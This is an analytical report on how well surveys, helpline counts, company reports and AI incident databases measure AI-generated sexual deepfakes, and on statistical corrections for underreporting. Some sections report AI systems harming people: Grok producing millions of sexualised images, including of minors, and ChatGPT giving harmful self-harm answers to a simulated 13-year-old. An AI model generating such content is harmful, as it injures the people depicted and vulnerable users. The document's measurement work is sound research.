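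| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked about | Share | Cases left out, besides unaware victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults in 10 countries, 2023 | Deepfake pornographic video of them, since age 18 | 1.2% made; 2.2% made, shared or threatened | Still images |
| UNICEF | About 11,000 children aged 12–17 in 11 countries | Picture turned into a sexual deepfake, past year | Up to about 4% in some countries | Children who are not online |
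| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16–18, 2026 | Sexual images shared without consent, with AI involved, before 18 | About 1.7% | Images nobody shared; "I don't know" answers |

The adult survey also suggests that unawareness is not the only reason for the Helpline's low count, because everyone in the 1.2% knew about the video. The UK was not among the ten countries surveyed, but if British adults knew of such videos at only a tenth of that rate, that would be about 65,000 people. Their cases would have built up over several years, but 63 reports a year is a tiny fraction of them, so most victims who know evidently go elsewhere or to nobody.

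A survey of victims can't count people who don't know that a fake image of them exists. A woman whose colleague secretly keeps one on his phone will answer no when asked if this has happened to her. Asking respondents about their friends doesn't solve the problem, because the friend has to know about the image and then tell the respondent, as Cubitt and colleagues point out about their own question on peers. Children without internet access can also be victims if someone copies their photos from a relative's page, and they are among the least likely to find out.

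Surveys may also overcount victims. In some of the countries UNICEF studied, up to two-thirds of children worried that someone might use AI to make sexual images of them, and a few who only suspected it had happened may have answered yes. One young Brazilian woman searched social media every week for years for a real picture that a man had of her, and never found it. Someone who only suspects that a fake exists similarly has no good way to answer the survey question.

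Offenders know about images that their victims don't. In the ten-country survey, 1.0% of adults admitted making deepfake pornography, and 0.7% admitted sharing it. But slightly more adults knew that someone had shared a deepfake of them (1.3%) than knew that someone had made one (1.2%). Since every shared video must first be made, we would expect this pattern if victims rarely learn of videos that stay private. However, the differences are small enough to be chance, and some offenders will have lied.

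Surveys could also ask offenders how many different people they have depicted. If each maker in that 1.0% had made videos of three adults, and no two makers had depicted the same person, about 3% of adults would have been victims, compared with the 1.2% who knew they were.

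## What do counts of user reports measure?

A count of user reports depends on both how much abuse takes place and how many victims report it, so it can rise while abuse falls. Reports of synthetic images to the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline hardly changed in 2025, while children reported more suspected fakes in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. Neither figure shows whether people were making more fakes.

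### How reporting changes a trend

Suppose 1,000 cases occur in a year and 10% of them lead to a report, which makes 100 reports. If 1,000 cases occur the next year but 15% lead to a report, the count rises by 50%, to 150, with no increase in abuse. The share reported depends on every step between a case and a count, from the victim finding the image to someone marking the record as AI-related.

When cases and the share reported both change, their growth factors multiply. A count can go from 100 to 150 in many ways:

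| Cases, first year → second year | Share reported, first year → second year | Growth factors | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 → 1,500 | 10% → 10% | 1.5 × 1 | 100 → 150 |
| 1,000 → 1,200 | 10% → 12.5% | 1.2 × 1.25 | 100 → 150 |
| 1,000 → 1,000 | 10% → 15% | 1 × 1.5 | 100 → 150 |
| 1,000 → 750 | 10% → 20% | 0.75 × 2 | 100 → 150 |

For small changes, adding the two growth rates gives roughly the growth in the count. If cases grow by 4% and the share reported grows by 5%, the sum is 9% and the count grows by 9.2%. The approximation gets worse for larger changes. In the second row, 20% and 25% add up to 45%, but the count grows by 50%.

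*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) splits the growth in cases again, into growth in exposure to AI and growth in harm per exposure. For example, it estimates that conversations in which American users raised suicide or self-harm with a chatbot tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though the risk per conversation fell from 60% to 33%.

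They also argue that comparing two periods is safer than trusting either total, because a bias that stays the same cancels out. That doesn't help much with image-based abuse, because the ways of reporting it keep changing. Since the start of 2025, children in the UK have gained a way to flag fakes, police in England and Wales have opened an online reporting service, and American platforms have had to accept removal requests. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* announced a new form with options for real and AI-generated images. If Microsoft publishes a count of reported AI images, part of any early rise will come from people getting used to the form.

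### Why one British count is flat and another is rising

The Helpline's count stayed roughly flat (58 in 2024, then 63), while Report Remove's rose (397 in 2025, then 420 in half a year). Several explanations fit these counts, and more than one may be true.

| Possible explanation | Children's count | Helpline's count |
|---|---|---|
| People are making more fakes | Rises if children find out about them | Stays flat if adults do not |
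| The increase came in 2026 | Includes January to June 2026 | Ends in December 2025 |
| Extortionists are using more fakes | The offender shows the child the image | Sextortion cases fell in 2025 |
| More victims know about the service | Campaigns have targeted teenagers | Many adult victims have never heard of it |
| Victims are getting used to a new option | Children could first flag fakes in 2025 | No similar change known |
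| Chance | Unlikely to explain so large a rise | Could hide a substantial rise or fall |

The two series barely overlap in time. Much of the publicity about AI-made sexual images followed a surge on X that began in the last days of December 2025, and the Helpline's figures for 2026 will be the first to include any resulting reports. The Helpline's numbers are also so small that, given chance variation alone, 58 and 63 are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a half in the underlying rate of reports.

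Publicity can greatly increase the number of reports children make. In 2024 IWF ran a six-week campaign on TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and other services, and reports to Report Remove from 13- to 15-year-olds rose by 90%, according to IWF's *How we build awareness, protect and influence*. If the campaign caused the rise, the count nearly doubled without any increase in abuse. IWF treats the growth in total reports as a success for its awareness work, but describes the growth in suspected fakes as a growing threat. Both could be right, since publicity may prompt more children to report while a growing share of their pictures are fake.

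The share of reports that involve suspected fakes would help to separate growth in abuse from growth in reporting. If publicity increases reports of real and fake images by the same proportion, that share stays the same. It was 21% in 2025. IWF's August announcement gave the number of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, which was 420, but not the total number of reports. If Report Remove received about 2,000 reports in that period, roughly twice the pace of 2025, the share was still 21% and suspected fakes grew no faster than other reports. A much smaller total would mean that fakes had become a larger part of the problem, or that more children had noticed the option to flag them.

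Publicity can also lower a count. The Helpline's sextortion cases fell from 1,163 in 2024 to 1,059 in 2025, and Mortimer hopes that awareness campaigns are part of the reason. The campaigns may have stopped people from falling for the scam. Or they may have taught victims to block the blackmailer and ignore the threats, so that fewer needed to call even though the number of attacks did not change.

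The Helpline's total number of reports rose by 11% in 2025, which SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Report* presents as a sign that the abuse is becoming more common. About nine-tenths of the extra reports were chatbot sessions, and direct contacts grew by 5.4%. Some of those sessions may have come from people who would previously have read the website and not been counted.

Reports of secret filming more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off. Secret filming itself is unlikely to have followed this pattern. Clients often mention it only in passing, so the count depends on whether staff log the remark, and a change in how they log it would produce the same pattern.

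### Who reports, and who does not

Men were 36.8% of the people who contacted the Helpline directly in 2025. More than half of them (53.3%) sought help with sextortion by criminal gangs, and men made up 94% of the clients with that problem. Excluding sextortion, about 750 men and 1,800 women contacted the Helpline. The Helpline did not know the gender of another 914 clients.

The share of men in the Helpline's figures depends on what is counted. Men made up 37% of the people who contacted it. About 570 women and 190 men, or 30.3% of the women and 12% of the men, said that someone had shared their images, so men were about 25% of this group. Women appeared in 98.9% of the images that the Helpline reported for removal. It reported an average of 10.9 images for each female client and 0.13 for each male client. Mortimer explains that women tend to have more images in circulation, on more sites.

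Report Remove has the opposite pattern. Boys appeared in 79% of the illegal images that children sent in 2025, and IWF's analysts describe a strong contrast with the girls they see on web pages reported by the public or found in their own searches. A boy who is being blackmailed has an urgent reason to use the service, while a girl who doesn't know her picture is on a website has no reason to. The sex ratio in either channel is therefore a poor guide to the ratio among victims.

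Who reports also affects the apparent mix of offenders. Current or former partners were responsible for 53.2% of the women's cases and 8.8% of the men's, while criminal gangs were responsible for 79% of the men's. If a campaign persuaded more men to report sextortion, the share of all reported cases involving partners would fall even if partners abused as many women as before.

Reports of where victims find images have a similar bias. General pornography sites were the most common location in the Helpline's data, at 26.8%, and private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6%. A stranger who recognises a woman on a public site can tell her, but she may never learn about pictures that a man sends to three friends, so private sharing is probably more common than 19.6% suggests.

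### Reports to AI companies

AI companies' report channels mostly serve the person who asked for the output, and a man who has made a fake nude of a colleague has no reason to report it.

These channels work better when the user is the person at risk. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's EU form. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks, without indicating which. The test did not involve images, but a real girl in that position would at least have seen the harmful answers.

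Grok is a partial exception because anyone can report the edits it posts in public threads. Images made in the separate Grok app stay hidden unless the user shares a link. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked both companies behind Grok how many harmful deepfakes Grok had produced. According to the Commissioner's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), X said it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery by 6 March 2026 after reports from users in Canada. xAI, which runs the separate app, said it had no reliable way to produce a figure.

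CCDH estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images worldwide between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. Canada has about 0.5% of the world's population. If Canadians were also 0.5% of the people shown, Grok would have made about 15,000 images of them in those eleven days, over a hundred times the 126 posts removed in more than two months. The comparison is rough because the estimate includes sexualised images that X's rules may allow, the 126 posts may include some that Grok did not make, and a Canadian user may have reported a picture of someone in another country.

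xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) explains that in May 2026 the company opened a removal process to anyone affected by intimate images on Grok, including images in users' conversations. A woman who has never used Grok can therefore ask for an image to be removed, if she knows about it. In *Letter to X re Nudify Apps* (2026), US senator Jon Ossoff's office asked X and xAI how many user reports of nude or sexually explicit Grok images they had received in the past year.

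Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* is one of the few sources that count requests from the people shown in non-consensual intimate images. In 2025, Microsoft received 1,086 requests to remove such images and acted on 723. The figure covers Bing and services such as OneDrive, Outlook and Xbox. It combines real and synthetic images and does not show whether any of Microsoft's own AI tools made them. The Helpline, which serves one country, had four times as many direct contacts that year, though many were about threats or sextortion.

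OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The company made these reports itself, so they don't show how many people complained about images of themselves. Its EU figures do include complaints from outside the company. They combine notices from users with notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with an official role in reporting illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that each notice is categorised by what the reporter alleged, and stays in that category even if a reviewer finds a different violation. The letter does not mention whether the person reporting is the person shown. Anthropic also publishes EU reports on moderation and complaints for some features of its Claude app.

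Platforms could count removal requests under the TAKE IT DOWN Act separately from complaints by other users, which could supply the missing count of reports by victims. Harlan and colleagues found that platforms define image-based abuse differently and put it in different places on their reporting forms, so comparing companies would still be difficult.

### AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Volunteers send links, mostly to news articles, to the AI Incident Database, whose human editors decide what to include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor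 held 9,218, along with 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record and pass it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. A fake nude that a man keeps on his phone fails at the first filter because the victim doesn't know it exists. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, about 1.6% would get through all six.

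News coverage favours some cases over others. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the volunteer database, notes that the press prefers surprising or controversial events, that only a small fraction of those it covers reach the database, and that nearly all the articles are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that another database, AIAAIC, is also skewed, with 46.9% of incidents (2025) in the United States and 5.9% in China. South Korea's Telegram cases were large enough to attract attention abroad, but a similar Telegram room in a smaller country might go unrecorded.

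A small group of 123 named contributors made 4,932 of the volunteer database's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or when time ran out.

The same habits distort trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists lose interest as incidents become routine. It concludes that underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention. The local paper may not cover the fiftieth nudify case at a school, even if the first was national news.

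Incident databases contain few accounts from victims themselves. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, and every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than a child. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the databases it used define an incident as a single event, which suits the posting of an image better than the harm that builds up over years as copies keep resurfacing.

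The entries also differ enormously in size. The OECD monitor has one entry for the surge of some 3 million sexualised images on X, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), and one for the audit of X's report forms, OECD's *X (Twitter) Fails to Remove AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes Reported as Nonconsensual Content*. The monitor classes the audit as an incident, although its own AI-written notes label two of the four news articles behind the entry as complementary information. The audit found a real failure in X's moderation, but it had no victims because the women in the images were fictional. A count of incidents gives the two entries equal weight.

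Duplicate entries can look like a trend when there is little evidence of one. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so coverage of a lawsuit or a follow-up story published weeks later can appear as a new incident.

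Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases' counts as minimums. They conclude that non-consensual sexual deepfakes are now so common that measuring them requires population surveys and data from AI companies and platforms instead.

### What reports do well

Each report is good evidence that at least one person came forward, so a count of reports is a minimum for the number of cases once duplicates and false reports are removed. Duplicates matter because a child can send several reports to Report Remove. The IWF's figure of over 4,000 young people who have used the service since June 2021 counts people rather than reports, so it is a safer minimum.

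Reports can also reveal new forms of abuse before a survey has a question about them, since people who contact a helpline can describe anything. Boys have sent Report Remove the collages that extortionists made to frighten them. These combine an intimate image with the boy's face, his contact list and a false accusation that he is a paedophile.

The Helpline records some of the effects of abuse on clients' lives. In 2025 clients reported the worsening of an existing mental health condition 225 times, suicidal thoughts 50 times and disruption at work 36 times. These counts are unsuitable for tracking trends. Reports of worsening conditions doubled from 111 in 2024 while reports of suicidal thoughts fell from 83, and the Helpline began collecting this data only in 2024, so staff may still have been getting used to the new system.

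Reports are most useful for dealing with the cases they describe. The 1,175 reports that the IWF acted on in 2025 contained 2,963 illegal images and 509 illegal videos, and companies can use hashes of these files to block further copies. Some children also attach chat logs that show the threats, which could help the police identify or prosecute an offender. When the victim is an adult, much of this evidence never reaches an investigator, because only 4% of people who contact the Helpline go on to report to the police.

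## Can the counts be corrected for underreporting?

If a survey has measured how often victims who know about the abuse report it, researchers can correct a count for those who did not. They cannot correct for victims who never learned of the image, because reports contain no information about people who had no chance to make one. Even for fraud, where records are much better, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only estimate that Americans aged 60 and over lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024.

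### Dividing by the reporting rate

The simplest correction divides the number of reports (R) by the reporting rate (r) to estimate the number of cases (N):

N = R ÷ r

Dividing the number of reports (R) by the share of victims who report gives an estimate of total cases. This is the same as multiplying R by the underreporting multiplier. Suppose 1,000 victims report in a year, and 20% of the 250 victims in a survey say they reported. The estimate is 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000 cases. Because the survey is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 25%, which gives 4,000 to 6,700 cases.

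| Reporting rate among 250 victims | Plausible range of the rate | Cases estimated from 1,000 reports | Plausible range of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44–56% | 2,000 | 1,800–2,300 |
| 20% | 15–25% | 5,000 | 4,000–6,700 |
| 5% | 2.3–7.7% | 20,000 | 13,000–43,000 |

The lower the reporting rate, the wider the range of estimated cases, even with the same number of victims in the survey. Most surveys put the share of victims who go to the police between 5% and 18%, so correcting police figures for image-based abuse will usually give very uncertain estimates.

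These ranges cover only sampling error. The reporting rate must also cover the same victims, period and receiving body as the reports it is used to correct. In the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, 38.8% of victims had made a formal report, which gives a multiplier of 2.6. Multiplying the Revenge Porn Helpline's 63 reports of synthetic images by 2.6 gives about 160 cases in the UK in 2025, which is far too low. A woman who filled in Instagram's form counts as a reporter in the survey, but the Helpline has no record of her. Correcting the Helpline's count would require the share of victims who contact the Helpline, which is so small that a survey would need thousands of victims to measure it.

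### What the fraud estimates assume

The best-documented corrections are for fraud. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers* (2025) starts its correction from the $2.4 billion that people aged 60 and over reported losing in 2024.

Part of the increase from $2.4 billion to $10.1 billion or more is not a correction for underreporting. The $2.4 billion covers only reports that gave the person's age, and it leaves out complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). For its estimate, the FTC included the IC3 complaints in its own database and assumed that people who gave no age were as likely to be over 60 as people with similar losses who gave their age. These two steps alone bring older adults' reported losses to about $5.3 billion.

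The FTC then divided the losses by reporting rates from a study by the economist Raval, who had the records of nine companies that the FTC had taken to court. Raval looked for each affected customer in the FTC's complaint database and in complaints from its partner organisations. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of customers had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

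The FTC's high estimate assumes that 6.7% of people who lost at least $10,000 reported it, and its low estimate assumes that all of them did. The difference matters because this group made up only 13% of people who reported a loss in 2024 but accounted for 93% of the money reported lost.

| Size of individual loss | Reported by older adults | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | $1.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $1.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
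| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | $3.3 billion (6.7% reported) | $3.3 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $5.1 billion | $5.1 billion (100% reported) | $75.7 billion (6.7% reported) |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $10.1 billion | about $81 billion |

The sums in the table are calculated from the FTC's rounded figures, so the high total is slightly below $81.5 billion. The whole difference between the two estimates comes from the reporting rate assumed for the largest losses. If half of the people with those losses had reported, the total would be about $15 billion, and if a fifth had, it would be about $30 billion. The FTC calls its low estimate very conservative and says it is not well understood how many people with large losses don't report them.

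Unlike a survey, Raval's study has a reporting rate that covers victims who never noticed a company had cheated them, because the company's records include them. Police could do something similar with image-based abuse. If they seized a phone containing fakes of 40 women, they could identify the women and check how many had reported. If one had, the rate would be 2.5%, and dividing the number of reports by that rate would give an estimate that includes unaware victims. But the police might have found the phone only because she reported it, and they would never see the phones of men whom nobody had reported. The rate would then be too high and the corrected total too low. The nine fraud cases may have the same bias if complaints helped the FTC decide which companies to sue.

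A reporting rate can also go out of date. The FTC cites research by Grosz and Raval, which found that reports rose substantially after a redesign made the agency's reporting website easier to use, with the largest increase among older people. Anyone who applied the old multiplier to the new reports would have counted the increase caused by the redesign as an increase in fraud.

The Consumer Federation of America applied a single reporting rate to all victims. In 2025, IC3 counted AI-related crime separately for the first time and received 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. The July 2026 update of the federation's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies those losses by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. The 7.1 is one divided by 14%, the share of financial fraud victims who had gone to law enforcement according to a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics.

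Using the multiplier this way assumes that victims of AI-related fraud in 2025 reported as often as fraud victims in general did in 2017. It also assumes that everyone who reports to any law enforcement agency ends up in IC3's records. Someone who told only the local police counts towards the 14% but not towards the $893 million, which makes the estimate too low. Victims who complained to IC3 without realising that a caller's voice was an AI clone also make it too low.

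Multiplying dollars by 7.1 also assumes that victims who didn't report lost as much, on average, as those who did, which probably makes the estimate too high. The average AI-related complaint was for about $40,000, whereas the median loss in an FTC survey of mass-market fraud was $100. For example, if 100 people lose $40,000 each and 900 lose $500 each, the true total is $4.45 million. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second report, 14% of victims have reported, and their losses come to about $2 million. Multiplying that by 7.1 gives $14.5 million, more than three times the true total.

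The Consumer Federation considers a multiplier of 7.1 conservative because some studies find reporting rates of only 4% to 5%, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25. The FTC makes two alternative assumptions about large losses, one that every victim reports and the other that 6.7% do. If nearly all of the $893 million came from losses of $10,000 or more, the true figure could be anywhere from $893 million to about $13 billion.

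Multiplying reported figures by a constant to correct for underreporting gives no new information about the trend. For example, the Consumer Federation's estimate of total losses from online scams and crimes grew by 25.8% between 2024 and 2025, the same percentage as reported losses.

### Testing a correction on deepfakes

The British survey of sexual deepfakes, with its rates of 7% depicted and 51% of those reporting to the police, makes it possible to check a correction against police figures. England and Wales have about 50 million people aged 16 and over, so the survey would imply:

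50 million × 0.07 = 3.5 million people depicted

3.5 million × 0.51 = 1.8 million people who went to the police

In recent years, police in England and Wales have recorded roughly 200,000 sexual offences a year. Sexual deepfakes have circulated widely since late 2017, about seven and a half years before the survey. Spread evenly over that time, 1.8 million reports would be about 240,000 a year, more than all recorded sexual offences. The police do not record every report as a crime, and they may have filed some of these reports as harassment, but neither explanation comes close to accounting for the difference. At least one of the two percentages must therefore be far too high for the population as a whole.

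A few mistaken answers could be responsible. If t is the true share of victims and f is the share of everyone else who wrongly say yes, then:

share who say yes = t + f × (1 − t)

If 0.5% of people are victims and 2% of non-victims wrongly say yes, about 2.5% of the sample will say yes, which is about five times the true share. Four out of five of those people will not be victims. The same 2% error rate hardly affects estimates of a common experience, since it would raise a true share of 40% only to 41.2%. Victims who wrongly say no can't offset the error, because a sample of 1,700 would include only eight or nine victims, compared with about 1,690 non-victims who could wrongly say yes.

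The 51% were only 52 of Crest Advisory's 1,700 respondents. Each respondent represents about 29,000 people. If victims made 20,000 reports a year, which is a tenth of all recorded sexual offences and probably a generous guess, they would have made 150,000 over the whole period. About five respondents would be enough to represent those reports. The other 47, less than 3% of the sample, would have clicked carelessly, misunderstood the question or made something up.

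Another survey gives some support to the 7%. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had experienced at least one form of AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18. This includes threats to share an image, which the British percentage may not. If 3.5 million people in England and Wales had been depicted, 150,000 reports would mean that 4.3% had gone to the police. That is close to the 5.2% of childhood incidents known to the police in the American survey by Mitchell and colleagues. But careless answers could have inflated the 7% in both surveys, because a larger sample reduces only sampling error.

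Any correction depends heavily on the reporting rate chosen. We would multiply police reports by about 2 if the rate were 51%, and by about 23 if it were 4.3%. The comparison with police records supports Crest's warning against generalising its results.

### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, without a survey. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

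Suppose that in one year 400 victims report to the police, 300 contact a helpline and 60 do both. The police have seen 60 of the helpline's 300 clients, or 20%. If they have also seen 20% of all victims, the 400 people on their list are a fifth of the total:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m = 400 × 300 ÷ 60 = 2,000

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. The two lists contain 640 different people, so the estimate includes another 1,360 who are on neither list. Chance variation in the overlap gives a range of about 1,600 to 2,400 for the total.

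The estimate is right only if people who contact the helpline are as likely as other victims to go to the police. In England and Wales they are probably more likely to, because the police's online reporting service connects victims to the Revenge Porn Helpline. The table shows how such links affect the estimate when the true total is 2,000.

| What happens | Police list | Helpline list | On both | Estimate |
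|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 400 | 300 | 60 | 2,000 |
| The police send another 100 victims to the helpline | 400 | 400 | 160 | 1,000 |
| 30 victims skip the helpline because the police have already helped them | 400 | 270 | 30 | 3,600 |
| Clerks fail to match 20 of the people on both lists | 400 | 300 | 40 | 3,000 |

Differences in victims' willingness to seek help lower the estimate, as referrals do. If half of the 2,000 victims would never contact any organisation, both lists come from the other 1,000. By chance, lists of 400 and 300 would then share about 120 people, and the estimate would be 1,000. Victims who do not know about the abuse are left out in the same way. A third list would let researchers measure how strongly pairs of lists are linked, but they would still have to make an assumption about people on none of them.

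Matching the lists is also difficult. Report Remove doesn't require a name, and a helpline can't give its clients' names to the police for a statistical exercise without their agreement. A victim may also give her real name to one body and only an email address to another. The two lists must also cover the same kind of victim. Report Remove serves children and the Helpline serves adults, so almost nobody could be on both lists in the same year.

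### Allowing for late reports

Some victims report years after the abuse, so the count for a recent year is still incomplete. Statisticians can use the reporting delays seen in earlier years to estimate how many reports are still to come. This requires the body that receives the reports to record both when the abuse happened and when the victim reported it.

In this invented example, the figures marked "est." are estimates:

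| Year of the abuse | Reports by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 180 |
| 2024 | 120 | 180 | 216 (est.) |
| 2025 | 150 | 225 (est.) | 270 (est.) |

In the first year after the abuse, the count grew by half, from 100 to 150 for 2023 and from 120 to 180 for 2024. In the second year, the count for 2023 grew by a further fifth, from 150 to 180. Applying the same growth to the 2025 count of 150 gives 150 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 270.

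The method assumes that victims wait as long to report as they used to. If a new online form leads people to report sooner, a larger share of the reports of abuse from 2025 will arrive in 2025, and the projection will be too high. Suppose 216 people eventually report abuse from 2025, the same as for 2024, but 150 of them do so in the first year because of the form. The method would predict 270, an overestimate of 25%.

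The example also covers only two years, while some of the women Schmidt and colleagues interviewed took many years to recognise what had happened to them. Nudify tools have not existed long enough for anyone to know how many of their victims will come forward after ten years. Even a perfect projection would count only the victims who eventually report. It would include a woman who discovers a fake in 2030 and reports it, but not one who never finds out.

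### Asking indirectly

Some victims won't admit the abuse even in an anonymous questionnaire. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing whether it happened to them. Researchers split the sample at random and give one half a list of harmless statements, such as "I have moved house in the past year". The other half gets the same list plus "someone has made a fake nude image of me". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 1.80 for the short list and 1.85 for the long one, about 5% of people must have counted the extra statement.

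This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because most of the variation in the answers comes from the harmless statements. If the answers have a standard deviation of one, which is typical for a short list, two groups of 1,000 people would give an estimate of 5% plus or minus about 9 points. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 77,000 people in each group. A direct question would need only about 1,800 people for the same precision, though it would miss everyone who lies. List experiments therefore suit common experiences better than rare ones. They also miss victims who are unaware of the abuse, who will leave out the extra statement just as they would answer no to a direct question.

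Researchers can also ask people how many victims they know. Suppose that 1,000 respondents each know 150 people and together know of 300 victims. That is 0.2% of their 150,000 acquaintances, which would be 20,000 people in a country of 10 million. The calculation assumes that respondents know about every victim among their acquaintances. If they know about only one in five, the corrected estimate is 100,000, and that fraction has to come from another survey.

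In the Australian survey by Cubitt and colleagues, at least one in 25 respondents had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18 or had a close friend who had, according to the Australian MP Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026). About 2% had experienced it themselves, so asking about friends seems to have added only about two percentage points. If each respondent had five close friends with the same 2% risk, and friends always told one another, about 11% should have said yes. The gap could exist because victims don't always tell their friends, or because victims tend to be friends with other victims, which would spread the same cases over fewer friendship groups.

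Witnesses can report abuse that the victim hasn't told them about. In the Crest survey, 160 people, or 9% of the sample, had seen a sexual deepfake of someone they knew. Döring and Le (2026), who study how people discuss deepfake pornography online, quote a Reddit user who discovered that their boyfriend was making it of their friends and family. That user could report several victims who may not have known about it. But an image passed around a class of 30 produces 30 witnesses, and one that its maker never shows anyone produces none. To estimate the number of victims from witness reports, a survey would need to ask how many different people each witness had seen in deepfakes, and how many others had seen the same images.

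### Asking perpetrators

Surveys of perpetrators, like the ten-country survey in which 1.0% of adults admitted making deepfake pornography, do not depend on what victims know. *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the United States. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 3.2% of them admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated intimate images without consent. A further 1.4% had done so with images altered without AI, and 0.5% were unsure whether AI had been involved. The ten-country survey asked only about making videos and covered different countries, so the higher figure does not show that the abuse tripled.

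Turning perpetrators into victims takes two more numbers:

victims = perpetrators × people targeted by each ÷ perpetrators per victim

In a country with a million adults, 3.2% of adults would be 32,000 perpetrators. If each targeted three people, and the average victim had 1.2 perpetrators, there would be 32,000 × 3 ÷ 1.2 = 80,000 victims, or 8% of adults. If each targeted six, there would be 160,000 victims, or 16%. The 7% of adults who say they were victims would be 70,000 people, which leaves 10,000 unaware or silent victims in the first case and 90,000 in the second.

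The 2026 survey does not seem to settle which is closer. The sharing question that Hedrih quotes asks how many times the respondent has posted, sent or shown such an image, so a man who sent one picture to ten friends could answer ten. Desroches and colleagues call for research into whether a small number of people make most sexual deepfakes. If 99 makers target one person each and one maker targets 500, the average is about six targets per maker, but a survey that missed the maker with 500 targets would find an average of one.

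Perpetrators also have reasons to lie. If only half admit what they did, the estimate should double. Careless answers would inflate the estimate. The 3.2% of the sample who said yes are about 230 people, and if one respondent in a hundred had ticked yes at random, those respondents would make up almost a third of the 230. The survey also misses foreign criminal gangs, whose members are unlikely to be on a consumer panel in Britain or Australia, and it covered only images of adults.

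Surprisingly, answers from both perpetrators and victims suggest that men are targeted more often than women. Among people who had shared AI-generated images, 56% said they had shared images of men and 41% images of women. According to Xinhua, men were also more likely than women to say they had been victims (10.2% against 3.8%). Men may be targeted more often in ways they find out about, such as sextortion. Young men may also be more likely to give careless or joking answers to both sets of questions. If more women than men do not know that images of them exist, that could explain part of the difference among victims, but not the answers of people who shared images.

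Asking perpetrators what share of the people in their images know the images exist would help more than a larger sample. If the answer was 40%, and 7% of adults knew they had been victims, the estimated total, including victims who do not know, would be 0.07 ÷ 0.4, or 17.5% of adults. But perpetrators may not know who has found out, and some will have reason to claim that the person knew and did not mind.

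### Victims with no chance of reporting

Corrections based on reports use each person who reports to represent other victims like them. Suppose that 100 victims are confident and half of them report, while 100 are frightened and a tenth of them report. Each confident reporter represents two victims and each frightened one represents ten, so the 60 reports give (50 × 2) + (10 × 10) = 200 victims, which is correct. If another 300 victims do not know about their images, none of them reports. The estimate is still 200 when the true total is 500, because multiplying zero reports by any number gives zero.

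| Method | Victims who would admit it in a survey but never report it | Victims who hide it even in a survey | Victims who do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by a reporting rate from a survey | Yes | No | No |
| Dividing by a rate from offenders' records | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the records are typical |
| Comparing two lists | No | No | No |
| Allowing for late reports | No | No | Only those who find out later and report |
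| List experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asking about friends | If the friend knows | If the friend knows | If the friend has seen the image |
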